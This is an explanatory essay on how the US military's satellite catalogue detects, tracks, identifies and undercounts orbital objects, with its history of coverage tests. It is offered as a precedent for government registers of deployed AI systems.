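# The satellite catalogue as a precedent for a register of deployed AI systems

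## What a catalogue, a register and space traffic management are

The satellite catalogue is the US military's list of artificial objects orbiting the Earth. Its first entry is the rocket that carried Sputnik 1 into orbit in October 1957. By November 2026 it held about 35,000 objects still in orbit, from working satellites down to fragments roughly 10 cm across. The US Space Force publishes most of it for free, and satellite operators in many countries rely on it to avoid collisions. Since the 1970s, states have also declared their launches to a separate register at the United Nations.

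Some governments now want shared lists of AI systems. An AI system here is a model together with the software and permissions through which people use it. Regulators cannot inspect a system, or warn anyone about it, if they do not know that it is running, and people harmed by it need to know who is responsible for it. Governments could also use a list to see how many powerful systems are in use and, when one fails, where similar ones are running. The satellite catalogue is one of the longest-running shared lists of hazardous machines, and much of what it can teach these governments depends on who supplies the entries.

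### Observation and declaration

A catalogue is a list compiled by observing things, whether or not their owners cooperate. A register is a list compiled from what owners or operators declare. The two kinds of list fail in different ways, although the words are near-synonyms in ordinary usage.

The US list is a catalogue. Radars and telescopes pick up an object, analysts work out its orbit, and the object goes on the list without anyone asking its owner. Russia and China, for example, did not have to report their objects for them to be included. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) gives a total of 33,098 catalogued objects in orbit on 4 May 2026, of which 17,540 were American, 6,586 came from Russia and other former Soviet states, and 5,633 were Chinese.

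The UN list is a register to which states must report the objects they launch. *Space Traffic Coordination* (Blount, 2021) explains that they must give each object's designation, date and place of launch, basic orbit and general function. Radar cannot measure an object's function.

Observation is much better at establishing where an object is than what it is for or whether anyone is still operating it. For example, CelesTrak's *Satellite Catalog (SATCAT)* (2026), a public website that republishes the US catalogue with its own additions, listed 17,422 active satellites on 15 November 2026. The European Space Agency's tally (ESA, 2026), updated on 2 November, put the number still functioning at about 15,800. Two weeks of launches cannot account for the difference of about 1,600. The two compilers probably apply different tests of what counts as working, and the satellites' owners could quickly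 settle which ones are.

Catalogues and registers also have different gaps. A catalogue misses objects that its sensors cannot detect or its compiler has no time to follow, while a register misses whatever owners forget to declare, declare late or prefer to hide. The measure that matters for both is coverage, which is the share of all items above a stated threshold of size or risk that are on the list. Coverage is especially hard to work out for a register, because the declarations contain no trace of what owners did not declare.

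Some lists mix the two methods. In its yearly report on the space environment, ESA (2026) separates "catalogued" objects, whose orbits a surveillance system has kept up to date for long periods, from "asserted" objects, which no surveillance system has reported but which must exist given how a mission was designed. An example of an asserted object is a rocket stage that releases its satellite and burns up before sensors have detected it repeatedly. Many objects are both, and neither group contains the other. ESA acknowledges that some objects are in neither group, such as those whose motion is too erratic for analysts to match one sighting with the next, and leaves them out of its counts.

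Most AI lists, whether in law or only proposed, are registers. Radar can track a satellite but not an AI system in a data centre, so whoever compiles the list generally has to ask the operator. The satellite catalogue is therefore not a close model for an AI register. It is more useful as evidence of how complete a list becomes when its compiler has decades of practice, a large budget and an independent means of observation. A compiler without independent observation loses the main check on false or missing entries, although an honest declaration can add something too small or too well hidden for any sensor to detect.

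### Orbits, speeds and debris

The two regions of space that matter most are low Earth orbit and geostationary orbit. Low Earth orbit extends up to an altitude of 2,000 km and holds most satellites, many of them in the crowded band between 400 and 600 km. Geostationary orbit is above the equator at an altitude of about 35,786 km. A satellite there circles the Earth in exactly one day, so it stays over the same point on the ground, which is why broadcasters and weather agencies value this orbit. It is harder to watch than low Earth orbit because radar echoes fade steeply with distance.

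Height also determines how long an object stays in orbit. Thin air at 400 km drags a dead satellite down within a few years. At 800 km the same satellite may circle for a century or more, and in geostationary orbit there is no air to bring it down.

Objects in low orbit travel in many directions, and at 550 km their orbital speed is about 7.6 km/s. Two objects at that height whose paths cross at an angle θ meet at a relative speed of 2 × 7.6 × sin(θ/2) km/s, which is about 10.7 km/s at a right angle and 15.2 km/s head-on. Ten kilometres per second is therefore a reasonable round figure for a collision in low orbit. Relative speeds are lower in geostationary orbit, where satellites travel at about 3.1 km/s and mostly in the same direction. Two geostationary satellites whose orbital planes differ by 15 degrees cross at about 0.8 km/s.

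Small pieces of debris do damage because energy grows with the square of speed. An aluminium ball 1 cm across weighs about 1.4 grams. At 10 km/s it carries some 70 kilojoules, about as much as a one-tonne car at a little over 40 km/h, and delivers it to a spot the size of a fingernail. Much smaller pieces can be dangerous too. In one of 168 test shots at White Sands, NASA fired a steel projectile 0.3 mm wide at 7 km/s into a prototype debris detector, and it left holes in all four layers, three thin films and then a foam panel. A hit like that can end a mission by piercing a fuel tank or wrecking a battery, though it will not shatter the spacecraft.

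NASA regards millimetre-sized debris as the greatest mission-ending penetration risk to spacecraft in low orbit, largely because there are on the order of 100 million pieces of it, compared with roughly 50,000 objects large enough to track. Nobody can catalogue these pieces individually. The best radars can detect some fragments a few millimetres across by pointing in a fixed direction and counting what passes through the beam, but each fragment crosses too quickly for analysts to determine its orbit precisely. NASA uses the counts as a statistical sample to estimate how many fragments there are. Unlike a catalogue, this sample cannot be used to warn an operator about a particular fragment.

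ESA defines debris as every artificial object in orbit or re-entering the atmosphere that no longer functions. This includes dead satellites, spent rocket stages, fragments, tools that astronauts dropped and covers that came off instruments. Many fragments come from explosions of leftover fuel or batteries. ESA counts more than 660 break-ups in orbit since 1957, and accidental ones have averaged nearly ten a year over the past two decades. Collisions have so far produced less debris than other kinds of break-up, but the long-term worry is that they will come to produce more. In 1978 Donald Kessler, a NASA scientist, described a chain reaction in which each collision makes fragments that cause further collisions. ESA expects debris in low orbit to keep increasing this way even if nobody launches anything again.

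### The catalogue's keepers and its size

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, kept the catalogue in its early decades as part of its missile-warning work. A new US Space Command took over in 1985, followed by US Strategic Command in 2002 and a re-established Space Command in 2019. The 18th Space Defense Squadron, a unit of about 115 people at Vandenberg in California, now does the daily work. According to the U.S. Space Force's April 2024 page *18th Space Defense Squadron*, the squadron directs a worldwide network of sensors on the ground and in space, administers the catalogue and shares the data with companies, universities and other governments. A second squadron in Virginia is its backup.

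The purpose is military. The same page lists support for astronauts and the peaceful use of space among the squadron's tasks, but it also contains the phrases "space superiority" and "combat-relevant understanding of the space situation". Civil operators use a by-product of this military work. The arrangement has served them well, but a body whose first duty is not to them decides what to follow closely and what to publish.

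Each object in the catalogue has a number, which it keeps permanently, even after it falls back to Earth. Number 1 is the Sputnik rocket and number 2 is Sputnik itself. Numbers are assigned roughly in the order objects are identified, not launched, so a fragment from an old satellite can have a high number. Each object also has an element set, a group of figures that describe its orbit and let anyone predict its position.

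The highest catalogue number is now larger than the number of objects catalogued, because the permanent numbers skip 70000 to 99999. The Space Force uses that range as temporary labels for objects it has not yet identified, according to Jonathan's Space Report (2026), the newsletter of the astronomer Jonathan McDowell. When the permanent numbers reached 69999 in July 2026, the next object became 100000. The sixth digit broke a good deal of software, because the standard format for sharing orbits dates from the age of punch cards and has room for only five. By mid-November the numbering had reached 101400. Subtracting the 30,000 skipped numbers gives about 71,400 objects catalogued since Sputnik, of which roughly half are still in space.

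CelesTrak counted 35,211 catalogued objects in Earth orbit on 15 November 2026:

| Type of object | Tracked | Restricted | Lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active satellites | 16,890 | 477 | 55 | 17,422 |
| Dead satellites | 2,830 | 66 | 42 | 2,938 |
| Rocket bodies | 2,221 | 64 | 23 | 2,308 |
| Other debris | 10,388 | 211 | 1,935 | 12,534 |
| Unknown | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| All objects | 32,337 | 818 | 2,056 | 35,211 |

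Objects are "restricted" if the United States does not publish their orbits. "Lost" objects, almost all of them debris, stay in the catalogue even though the sensors no longer provide a current orbit for them, so an entry does not guarantee that anyone knows where the object is.

The table also shows how quickly the number of active satellites has grown. ESA notes that debris has outnumbered operational satellites since 1957, but the gap in the catalogue has narrowed because companies are launching communications satellites by the thousand. The catalogue now lists about 17,800 dead or unidentified objects and 17,400 active satellites. Operators added more than 4,000 satellites in 2025 alone. The two totals are close only among catalogued objects. ESA treats the catalogued totals for satellites and rocket bodies as close to the true numbers, and those for debris as a lower limit.

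Some published totals are larger than the US catalogue and easily mistaken for its size. U.S. Space Forces - Space's *How S4S-CJFSC supports human spaceflight, NASA* (2026) puts the number of objects the US network tracks at "nearly 50,000". The difference is mostly what the military calls analyst objects, which sensors have detected and analysts follow, but which nobody has yet tied firmly to a launch or a parent object. The published catalogue omits them. In April 2025 the U.S. Space Force's *Mission Delta 2* page put the number of tracked objects at 47,800, including 17,500 analyst objects. ESA's figure of about 47,360, from November 2026, covers the catalogues of several surveillance networks. The figure for the US catalogue itself is 35,211. All of these totals are well below the 68,450 objects larger than 10 cm that ESA estimates to be in orbit.

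### Space traffic management

Space traffic management means the rules, data sharing and warnings intended to keep objects in orbit from colliding. The term comes from air traffic management, but space traffic management currently involves much less control. An air traffic controller can order a pilot to change altitude, while no international body can order an operator to move a satellite, and most debris cannot be steered at all.

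Current practice is looser than space traffic management. Blount, a space lawyer, prefers the term "space traffic coordination", in which states and companies share information and each operator decides what to do. "Management" implies supervision and control, and according to Blount, states are unwilling to accept an outside authority in a region they consider vital to their security. The record up to 2021 supports this view. The UN committee on outer space had produced no new treaty since the Moon Agreement of 1979, and talks on a non-binding code of conduct that the European Union proposed had stalled. Blount hopes that the practice of sharing data will gradually become law, and thinks a full management system will eventually be necessary.

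Blount uses two agreements from outside orbital traffic as models. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for naval manoeuvres so that captains could recognise normal behaviour and avoid a clash. A later, legally non-binding international code on ballistic missiles commits its members to announce launches in advance. Both are encouraging examples of rivals cooperating without an outside enforcer. It probably helped that the major powers could check on one another, since a captain can see the other ship and early-warning satellites can spot a missile launch. Coordination may be harder to sustain where one side cannot verify what the other reports.

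Even voluntary coordination depends on the catalogue. Under the space agencies' debris guidelines, operators should limit the chance of an accidental collision with "known objects" and consider avoidance manoeuvres where reliable orbital data exist. An operator who follows the guidelines fully can still collide with an object that is missing from the catalogue.

For now, most of the world's civil operators get their data from the US military. The United States has been trying to hand the civilian side to the Office of Space Commerce, in the Commerce Department, which is building the Traffic Coordination System for Space, or TraCSS. The name uses "coordination", in line with Blount's advice. More than 70 satellite owners and operators had joined by August 2026, but the system was still in pilot mode because of uncertainty over its budget (Jewett, 2026, *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains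 in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*).

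## How an object gets into the satellite catalogue

The US military can warn an operator about a fragment only if it knows the fragment's orbit, and working that out takes much more than spotting the fragment on radar. Suppose leftover fuel bursts an old rocket stage 800 km up, and one of the pieces is 12 cm across. The piece circles the Earth every 101 minutes, transmits nothing, and travels among several hundred others from the same explosion. It may not get a catalogue number for weeks or years, if it gets one at all.

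Major Phoebe Jackson of US Space Command gave a detailed public account of the procedure in *Small Satellite Debris Catalog Maintenance Issues* (1990). The computers and many of the sensors have changed since then, but the Space Force still describes the work in much the same terms.

Satellites are usually easier to catalogue than fragments. Early-warning satellites detect the launch, ground sensors look for whatever the rocket carried up, and the owner has often already announced the payload. According to Jackson, the catalogue takes a satellite's name, launch date and launch site from the owner's announcement, so even a list built by observation relies partly on declarations. Nobody announces a fragment, so analysts have to work backwards from its orbit to identify it.

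### Detection and matching

*Space Surveillance* (Kelso, 1997) reports that the sensors made up to 80,000 observations a day, too few to follow 8,500 objects continuously. So operators predicted where each object should be and checked periodically that it was there.

No one has predicted where an unknown fragment will be, so its discovery depends on the few radars that search a wide area. Jackson names three: the Navy's radar fence across the southern United States, and large radars at Eglin in Florida and Cavalier in North Dakota. Objects whose orbits stayed close to the equator never crossed the Navy's fence, but Kelso estimated that more than 80% of the objects in orbit crossed it twice a day.

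When a sensor detects an object, its computer compares the detection with the predicted positions of objects on file. *Prospects for Improving the Space Catalog* (Schumacher, 1996) describes how this worked at Naval Space Command, which ran the backup control centre. The sensors correctly matched at least 90% of observations on their own. The centre then searched the whole catalogue for matches to the rest and usually found them for about 94%. That left roughly 0.6% of all observations unmatched, or some 500 a day at Kelso's rate.

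A detection that matches no orbit on file after the search is called an uncorrelated target. It may be a known satellite that has manoeuvred or whose element set is too old to give a good prediction, so analysts loosen the matching tolerances and try again before they treat it as a new object.

Schumacher thought the system worked largely because almost everything the sensors saw was already in the catalogue. The military had built the list gradually since 1957 and had never had to identify thousands of unknown objects at once. He doubted that the network of the time could have rebuilt the catalogue from nothing.

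### From a track to an orbit

A track is a series of observations of one object, usually from a single pass over a sensor. Jackson's rule of thumb was that the first track of an unknown object should last at least 5.5% of its orbital period. That is about 5 minutes for an object that circles the Earth in 90 minutes, and 44 minutes for one that takes 800. The 12 cm fragment needs a track of about five and a half minutes. If it crosses only the edge of a radar's field of view, the analysts get a detection but not a usable orbit.

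Even a good track gives an orbit that is reliable for only a few revolutions, because small errors accumulate. If the estimated average radius of the orbit is off by δ, the predicted position slips along the path by about 3πδ on every revolution. A 1 km error in the radius therefore puts the predicted position off by about 9 km after one revolution and more than 130 km after a day. A second, later sighting cuts the error sharply, because the time between the two sightings gives the period far more precisely than five minutes of measurement.

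The first formal element set, which Jackson calls "Element Set 1", required observations spread around the orbit or over time. Analysts could use observations from any three sensors, from two sensors at least half a revolution apart, or from one sensor on separate revolutions. After that, they could maintain the set with fairly few periodic observations.

The hard part is showing that two detections are of the same fragment. In Schumacher's time, analysts kept unmatched detections for up to 30 days for low orbits and 60 days for high ones. After that, the predictions were so inaccurate that a correct match was almost impossible. Radar could therefore detect a fragment repeatedly, but only once every couple of months, without analysts ever determining its orbit.

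Where the tracks were too short or sparse, Schumacher's centre used a program that drew an orbit through every pair of positions and tested each orbit against the remaining data. The number of pairs among *n* detections is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so 15,000 detections (500 a day for 30 days) form more than 110 million pairs. The original program took several days to process five days of data. By September 1996, a version running on 11 workstations could process 30 days of data in about half a day.

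A known explosion makes the search much easier. Once analysts have orbits for some of the pieces, they can trace them back to the time and place where they meet, and every other piece must have passed through the same point. When a Pegasus rocket stage broke up in June 1996, it produced over 670 trackable pieces, the most from any break-up until then. Within weeks, hardly any detections of its debris remained unmatched. A wait of weeks is therefore plausible for the 12 cm fragment, provided several radars can detect it regularly.

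Pieces that come off a satellite without an obvious explosion are harder to identify. Cataloguing also requires human judgement, even with computers. Labit's *Navigating the Orbital Racetrack*, a Space Force article on the squadron that keeps the catalogue, describes matching uncorrelated tracks as "a manually intensive process" that can take a long time.

### Finding the launch it came from

A reliable orbit alone does not get an object into the catalogue, because only objects with known origins are entered, according to the National Research Council's *Orbital Debris* (1995). Jonathan McDowell's page *Analyst Objects* gives three traditional tests for a newly found piece of debris: it has stayed in space for more than one full orbit, analysts have tracked it in a well-determined orbit for some time, and they have traced it to a particular launch.

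An object's international designation consists of the year of its launch, the number of the launch that year, and letters for the piece. The launch also indicates which country to list as the owner. After a break-up, the largest piece keeps the original object's identity, and the others take the next free letters and then get their own catalogue numbers. The Russian space station Mir, launched in 1986, had number 16609. Kelso notes that a load of rubbish thrown out of it years later became piece MA of the same launch, with number 24673.

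Tracked objects that have not passed all three tests remain analyst objects. According to Jackson, 370 element sets had no registration information in June 1990. That was equivalent to about 6% of the 6,170 payloads, rocket bodies and pieces of debris in her table for the same date. By February 2022 the Space Force was reporting 17,600 analyst objects.

Some of these are hard to trace to a launch even when their orbits are well known. McDowell describes a cloud of debris that came mostly from three American Delta rocket stages that exploded in 1973, 1975 and 1977. An analyst can be fairly sure that a given piece came from one of the three but cannot tell which. In the popular orbits that pass over each place at the same local time every day, there may be too many candidate launches to make a shortlist.

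Only some analyst objects are well-tracked pieces of debris that have yet to be named. McDowell found that some of the temporary numbers had been reused for quite different objects, and that others had only one or two element sets. Slightly under 700 in the published data were clearly persistent objects, which is a minimum because the Space Force had released orbits for only a small part of the 17,600.

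Requiring a known origin makes sense for record-keeping, but an object's origin has little to do with how dangerous it is. A fragment with a known orbit can wreck a satellite just as easily whether or not anyone knows which object it came from. Any list that requires an owner for every entry will tend to leave out the things whose owners are hardest to identify.

An entry may also have a number without a firm identity. McDowell's own catalogue, *GCAT*, gives the example of three small, similar-looking satellites that fail as soon as they leave their carrier. Radar can track all three, but even their owners cannot tell which is which. The official catalogue lists them as "OBJECT C" and so on, but McDowell assigns the satellites' names arbitrarily and flags them as uncertain.

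### Which objects get sensor time

The procedure needs repeated observations, and the military has never had enough sensors to observe every object as often as analysts would like. In 1990 the network had 26 sensor systems. Most mechanical radars could follow only one object at a time. They were used mainly for high-priority objects such as payloads and rocket bodies, and Jackson says they had no time left for small debris. The telescopes were busy tracking objects in distant orbits. Phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, could follow several objects at once, but only a few were sensitive enough to track pieces smaller than 10 cm.

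Jackson also gives a reason nobody was fixing this: "there is currently no military requirement to track small debris". The command lacked the capability and was not developing it. Jackson's statement is the best primary evidence that the catalogue omitted some objects because its compilers considered them unimportant. It does not show that they chose not to track debris they could have tracked, since most of the sensors could not detect it. But the lack of a requirement helps explain why the sensors were not improved, as a requirement would have justified paying for better ones.

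Cost was a serious obstacle to enlarging the catalogue. Jackson thought the existing network might handle a catalogue twice the size, though communications between the sensors and the centre could become a bottleneck. A tenfold increase would probably need new sensors, more computers and better communications.

*Space Surveillance Operations* (2004), a U.S. Strategic Command directive since released with redactions, calls the same shortage of sensors the most important limiting factor. Staff gave each object to be tracked a category and a suffix, which set its priority and how many observations the sensors should collect. U.S. Strategic Command classed several large radars as "collateral", meaning that they contributed to space surveillance but had a different main job, such as missile warning.

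A 12 cm fragment is just above the traditional 10 cm limit, so it is eligible for the catalogue. But it is faint and of little military interest. If its parent object explodes during a busy week for the tracking network, the repeat observations needed to determine the fragment's orbit reliably may be delayed.

### Lost objects

An object can also be lost after it has been catalogued. Its element set goes out of date unless sensors keep observing the object, and eventually nobody can match a new detection to the old orbit. Schumacher points out that radar may still be detecting a "lost" object. The sensors report it as an uncorrelated target, so it appears to be new even though the catalogue already has an entry for it.

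By CelesTrak's count, about 15% of catalogued debris is lost, compared with a little over 1% of dead satellites and rocket bodies. Debris is generally smaller and harder to track, and its lower priority probably adds to the losses, though the totals don't show how much each cause contributes.

Trackers do sometimes lose larger objects. Gizmodo's *Missing Satellite Found After 25 Years of Being Lost in Space* describes S73-7, a 66 cm American calibration satellite launched in 1974. It was supposed to inflate into a balloon in orbit but failed to. Radars tracked it in the 1970s, lost it, found it in the 1990s and lost it again. The Space Force found it in 2024. McDowell suggested that the tracked object could be a non-metallic piece of the balloon and so might reflect radar poorly.

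A bad solar storm can threaten many entries at once. In March 1989 a storm disturbed the upper atmosphere and changed the drag on low satellites in ways that the orbit models did not capture, so predictions went wrong for an unprecedented number of objects. Schumacher explains that the problem could have fed on itself, because sensors with outdated predictions match fewer observations, which leaves the centre more unmatched ones to sort out and delays the next predictions further. He writes that the storm endangered the integrity of the catalogue. The military later changed some procedures to make a repeat less likely, but he thought the only safe protection was far more computing capacity than routine work required.

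### Late entries and a misleading trend

Slow cataloguing also affects measurements of how fast debris is accumulating, because researchers use the catalogue to make them. *The Kessler Syndrome* (2010), by Kessler, Johnson and colleagues, compares the 1976 catalogue with a later reconstruction. The 1976 catalogue held 3,866 objects, but about 5,000 of the objects then in orbit could have been in it. Analysts had not yet tracked and entered the rest. The catalogue was therefore only about 77% complete, even when measured against what the military itself later catalogued. Tests with more sensitive instruments also found uncatalogued objects, but the 77% figure does not come from those tests.

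The delay later made the number of objects in orbit appear to grow more slowly than it did. Over the long run, the catalogue grew by about 300 objects a year, but growth seemed to slow between 1989 and 2007. Kessler and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown to real changes. High solar activity brought many fragments down, and from the early 1980s rocket operators had corrected designs and procedures that left spent stages prone to explode. But cataloguing was also abnormally slow. At times as many as 2,000 objects, nearly seven years of growth at the usual rate, were being tracked but had not been catalogued.

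Anyone who relied on the published totals could have given the new debris measures too much credit. Kessler and colleagues do not estimate how much of the slowdown was real, so the 2,000 objects are not necessarily a full correction. They do show that the most recent part of the curve is the least reliable. Their reconstruction put about 15,000 catalogued objects in orbit at the time of writing, and they expected that figure to rise as analysts added fragments that were already in orbit.

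### New radars, software and commercial sensors

The largest recent change in detection is the Space Fence, a radar on Kwajalein in the Marshall Islands that entered service on 27 March 2020. Before then, the US network tracked more than 26,000 objects, according to SatNews (2020). By April 2025 it tracked 47,800, according to the Space Force. Part of the rise came from the thousands of satellites that companies launched in between, rather than from the new radar.

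Better detection has not cleared the identification backlog. There were 17,500 analyst objects in April 2025, almost as many as in February 2022, though many of the individual objects may have changed. They made up about 37% of everything tracked. *More Congested*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that a general told the US Senate around 2010 that the military was tracking about 21,500 objects, of which 6,800 (32%) were "unknown". The categories may not match exactly, but analysts seem to have been unable to identify about a third of tracked objects for well over a decade.

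The Space Fence radar has not removed the need for repeated observations either. In Defense Daily's *US Space Force Looks Beyond Space Fence Radar To Improve Tracking*, published the year after the radar entered service, the Space Force said that the radar met its design requirements but that tracking now required faster revisits, more capacity and greater sensitivity.

In September 2025 the Space Force accepted ATLAS, a software system for matching observations, maintaining the catalogue and planning sensor time. It is to replace SPADOC, an older system that Jackson expected to be upgraded in 1991 and 1995. Ayre reports in *ATLAS* that in the system's first six months or so, the squadron used it to process more than 120 launches, catalogue more than 1,883 objects and generate over 22.4 million element sets, or more than 120,000 element sets a day. At 2025's launch rate, new satellites alone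 could account for most of the catalogued objects, so that figure does not show whether old fragments are being added any faster.

Commercial radars now provide a second list to compare with the military one. LeoLabs (2025), an American radar company, reports a catalogue of nearly 25,000 objects in low orbit. It says it tracks 99.3% of the US military's public catalogue (presumably the low-orbit part), including 99.96% of the satellites and 98.56% of the debris. The Commerce Department and the Space Force awarded a joint contract to license the data in September 2025. The overlap is good evidence that a private company can track objects the military has already found, but it reveals little about objects that both have missed.

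Commercial sensors have to be rationed too. The Space Force's Joint Commercial Operations cell, which buys data from private operators, sends them a ranked list of objects to watch. The cell's *JCO Mission Gaps* (2025) puts collection on high-interest objects in low orbit at only 5% of what the cell needs. The cell wants to see high-priority objects in low orbit every 30 minutes, far more often than routine cataloguing requires, so the shortfall does not mean that 95% of them are lost.

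The cell is also automating some of the work that Schumacher's analysts did by hand. Its Dungeons and Dragons program turns uncorrelated tracks into candidate orbits and runs them backwards to look for a point of origin. If it finds none, it checks whether the object might be a threat. The program keeps its own catalogue of objects missing from the 18th Squadron's list, so an object with no known parent can still get an entry and a place in the queue for further tracking, particularly if it looks dangerous.

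## How many objects the catalogue missed

In about 1990, the catalogue was missing roughly half or more of the orbiting objects that were at least 10 cm across. People often claim that it was already missing at least half of all objects by the 1970s, but nobody had measured coverage down to 10 cm then. Radar tests in that decade found a much smaller gap, but their equipment could hardly have detected a large one.

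The usual source for the claim is Kessler's *Collisional Cascading* (1991), a paper on runaway debris growth. It reported that recent telescope measurements showed the catalogue to be "about 50% complete" down to 10 cm. Popular versions tend to drop the size limit, turn "about" into "at least" and date the finding a decade or more too early. Kessler also warned that counts near an instrument's limit are hard to interpret. Telescopes measure brightness and radars measure echo strength, neither of which gives an object's size directly.

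Some versions describe the published count as 50% too low, which can mean two things. Suppose the list has 5,000 entries. If it is missing 50% of the objects in orbit, there are 10,000 objects and coverage is 50%. If the true number is 50% higher than the list, there are 7,500 objects, coverage is 67%, and a third are missing. Kessler meant the first, because he added that the true density of objects should be double the catalogued density. In general, if a test finds *r* times as many objects as expected from the list, coverage is 1/*r*.

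### The radar tests of 1976 and 1978

Preston Landry, a civilian analyst at NORAD, ran the first test of the catalogue's coverage on 31 July and 1 August 1976 for debris researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center. He used PARCS, a large north-facing missile-warning radar in North Dakota. *Orbital Debris: A Chronology* (Portree and Loftus, 1999) reports that the radar made 8,445 detections in about 12 hours and that 17.7% of them (about 1,500) matched nothing in the catalogue, which means the catalogue covered about 82% of the detections.

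The gap was much wider below 400 km, where 90% of the objects detected were not in the catalogue. The researchers thought that many fragments are too small for the radar to detect at greater heights. Thin air gradually drags them down, and they become detectable only shortly before they burn up. If so, the low-altitude detections implied a larger undetected population higher up. But a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 844, had broken up a few days before the test, and its debris may have inflated the low-altitude count.

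NORAD repeated the test from 21 to 23 August 1978, in six sessions of 84 minutes, with no recent breakup to confuse the result. This time the analysts counted separately the objects that the radar had tracked too poorly to classify. They found 5,586 known objects, 437 unknown and 379 undetermined. Coverage was therefore 87% if none of the undetermined objects were in the catalogue and 93% if all of them were. The share of unknowns was again high at low altitudes, at 80% below 300 km. It also nearly doubled directly above the radar, where the radar was most sensitive, so a more sensitive radar would probably have found more unknown objects everywhere.

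To prepare the radar for the second test, Kessler, Landry and colleagues lowered the signal strength at which it registered an object and removed a software filter that discarded the smallest echoes (*Ground Radar Detection of Meteoroids in Space*, 1980). The radar could not do its normal work with these settings, so NORAD had to give up 8.4 hours of normal operation. The more sensitive radar also picked up objects that were not satellites. Thirty-seven objects appeared to be moving too fast to stay in orbit, and 31 of these were probably meteoroids (small natural rocks).

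Both tests must have counted many objects more than once, because they recorded more detections of known objects than there were catalogued objects in orbit. In 1976 about 6,950 detections matched listed objects, but only about 5,000 of the objects NORAD ever catalogued were in orbit at the time. In 1978 there were 5,586 detections of known objects, while Portree and Loftus give 5,170 objects in orbit at the end of the year, some of them far beyond the radar's range. An 84-minute session is slightly shorter than the fastest possible orbit, so an object would rarely have appeared twice in one session, but it could have appeared in several of the six sessions.

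Repeat passes can distort the percentages. Suppose the radar detects 100 listed satellites three times each and 100 unlisted fragments once each. Only 25% of the 400 detections are unlisted, although the catalogue is missing half of the objects. Something like this probably happened, since a radar can detect a large satellite on most passes but a small fragment only when it passes fairly close. Outdated element sets may have caused the opposite error by leaving some detections of listed satellites unmatched, particularly in 1976, when the analysts did not set doubtful cases aside.

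The main limitation was the radar. Kessler (1985), in *NORAD's PARCS small satellite tests (1976 and 1978)*, concluded that the tests only slightly improved on NORAD's normal ability to detect objects. The tests therefore show that the catalogue accounted for 80 to 90% of detections by a radar slightly better than the ordinary network, but not how many smaller objects both had missed. Outsiders could not easily work out that number, because the radar's chance of detecting an object of a given size at a given distance was classified.

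### Telescopes and dark fragments

Telescopes could detect objects that were too small for the network's radars. Most of those radars used long radio waves, about 70 cm for PARCS. When an object is much smaller than the wavelength, the strength of its echo is proportional to the sixth power of its diameter. Halving the diameter therefore cuts the echo by a factor of 64, but it cuts the reflected sunlight by only a factor of four.

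In early 1984 the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which does research for the US military, looked for debris with two 31-inch telescopes in New Mexico. Both followed the same stars overhead while video cameras recorded whatever crossed the field of view. The search was possible for only about an hour at a time, when the sky was dark but objects 500 to 1,000 km up were still in sunlight. The laboratory needed two telescopes to exclude meteors, which burn up below 120 km. An object that close appears in noticeably different positions against the stars from two places on the ground.

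The telescopes detected about 4 fragments an hour where the catalogue predicted 1.3, which implies that the catalogue covered 33% of them. In two hours of exceptionally clear sky, they detected 8 an hour, which implies 16% coverage if the same prediction applied. In an early analysis, presented in the November 1984 briefing *Orbital Debris Hazard*, Kessler reported eight times as many objects as the catalogue predicted. He estimated that 40,000 objects larger than 1 cm were in low orbit.

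*A Partial History of Orbital Debris*, by Kessler, later described two mistakes in the early analysis. The first was counting some meteors as debris. Many objects had crossed the field of view so fast that, if they were in orbit, they would have had to be below 500 km, and many of these were moving in directions that matched no orbit used for a launch. Kessler and two colleagues went through the tapes again in 1985 and excluded every doubtful case. They still found two to three times as many objects as the catalogue predicted, which puts the catalogue's coverage between 33 and 50%.

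The researchers' second mistake was to assume that fragments were shiny, so that a faint one must be about 1 cm across. They began to doubt this after the US Air Force destroyed the Solwind satellite in a weapons test in September 1985. A NASA scientist flew above the clouds over Alaska with a telescope and found only two of the fragments, while PARCS was detecting hundreds. Kessler remembered that fragments from laboratory impact tests had been covered in black soot. Infrared measurements later confirmed that most debris is very dark.

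Fragments typically reflect only about 10% of the light that falls on them, according to the National Research Council's 1995 report. Brightness is proportional to reflectivity times the square of the diameter, so a fragment that reflects a tenth as much light as a polished sphere must be √10, or about 3.2, times as wide to look equally bright. An object that appears to be 1 cm across is therefore more than 3 cm across. Karl Henize, a former astronaut on the NASA team, also found an error in the telescopes' original calibration. With both corrections, the smallest objects the telescopes could detect were not much smaller than 10 cm.

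The catalogue missed half or more of the objects nearly 10 cm across, so it was badly incomplete at about the size that people commonly gave as its limit. A large gap at 1 cm would have been unremarkable, because nobody had expected the military to follow fragments that small. Kessler's figure of 50% in 1991 came from later telescope work by Henize and John Stanley.

Further evidence came in 1984 from PARCS, a radar that routinely detected objects as small as 8 cm, though its operators normally ignored them. A NASA contractor examined the data and made a preliminary finding of at least a thousand uncatalogued objects between 8 and 20 cm across. The catalogue held 5,266 objects at the time, so it covered at most 84% of objects 8 cm or larger.

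In May of that year the radar also detected more than 130 fragments of Cosmos 1405, a Soviet satellite that had broken up the previous December. NORAD had catalogued 33 of them, about 25%, through its normal tracking. The case is a poor guide to the catalogue as a whole, because the breakup was only five months old and some fragments may still have been waiting to be entered.

| Test | Result | Coverage |
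|---|---|---|
| PARCS radar, 1976 | 8,445 detections, 17.7% unlisted | 82% of detections |
| PARCS radar, 1978 | 5,586 known, 437 unknown, 379 undetermined | 87–93% of detections |
| PARCS radar, Cosmos 1405 debris, 1984 | Over 130 detected, 33 listed | About 25% |
| Telescopes, 1984, early analysis | 8 times the number predicted | 13% |
| Telescopes, 1984, average rate | 4 an hour, 1.3 predicted | 33% |
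| Telescopes, 1984, doubtful cases removed | 2 to 3 times the number predicted | 33–50% |
| Telescopes, about 1990 | Objects down to 10 cm | About 50% |

### How coverage changes with size

In 1995 the National Research Council estimated that the catalogue was 90 to 99% complete for objects larger than 20 cm in low orbits inclined more than 30 degrees to the equator, where most low satellites are. It said the catalogue was not complete at 10 cm. The estimate is much more favourable than Kessler's but doesn't contradict it, because the two figures are for different sizes. Kessler was a member of the Committee on Space Debris, which wrote the report, so it was not an independent check on his work.

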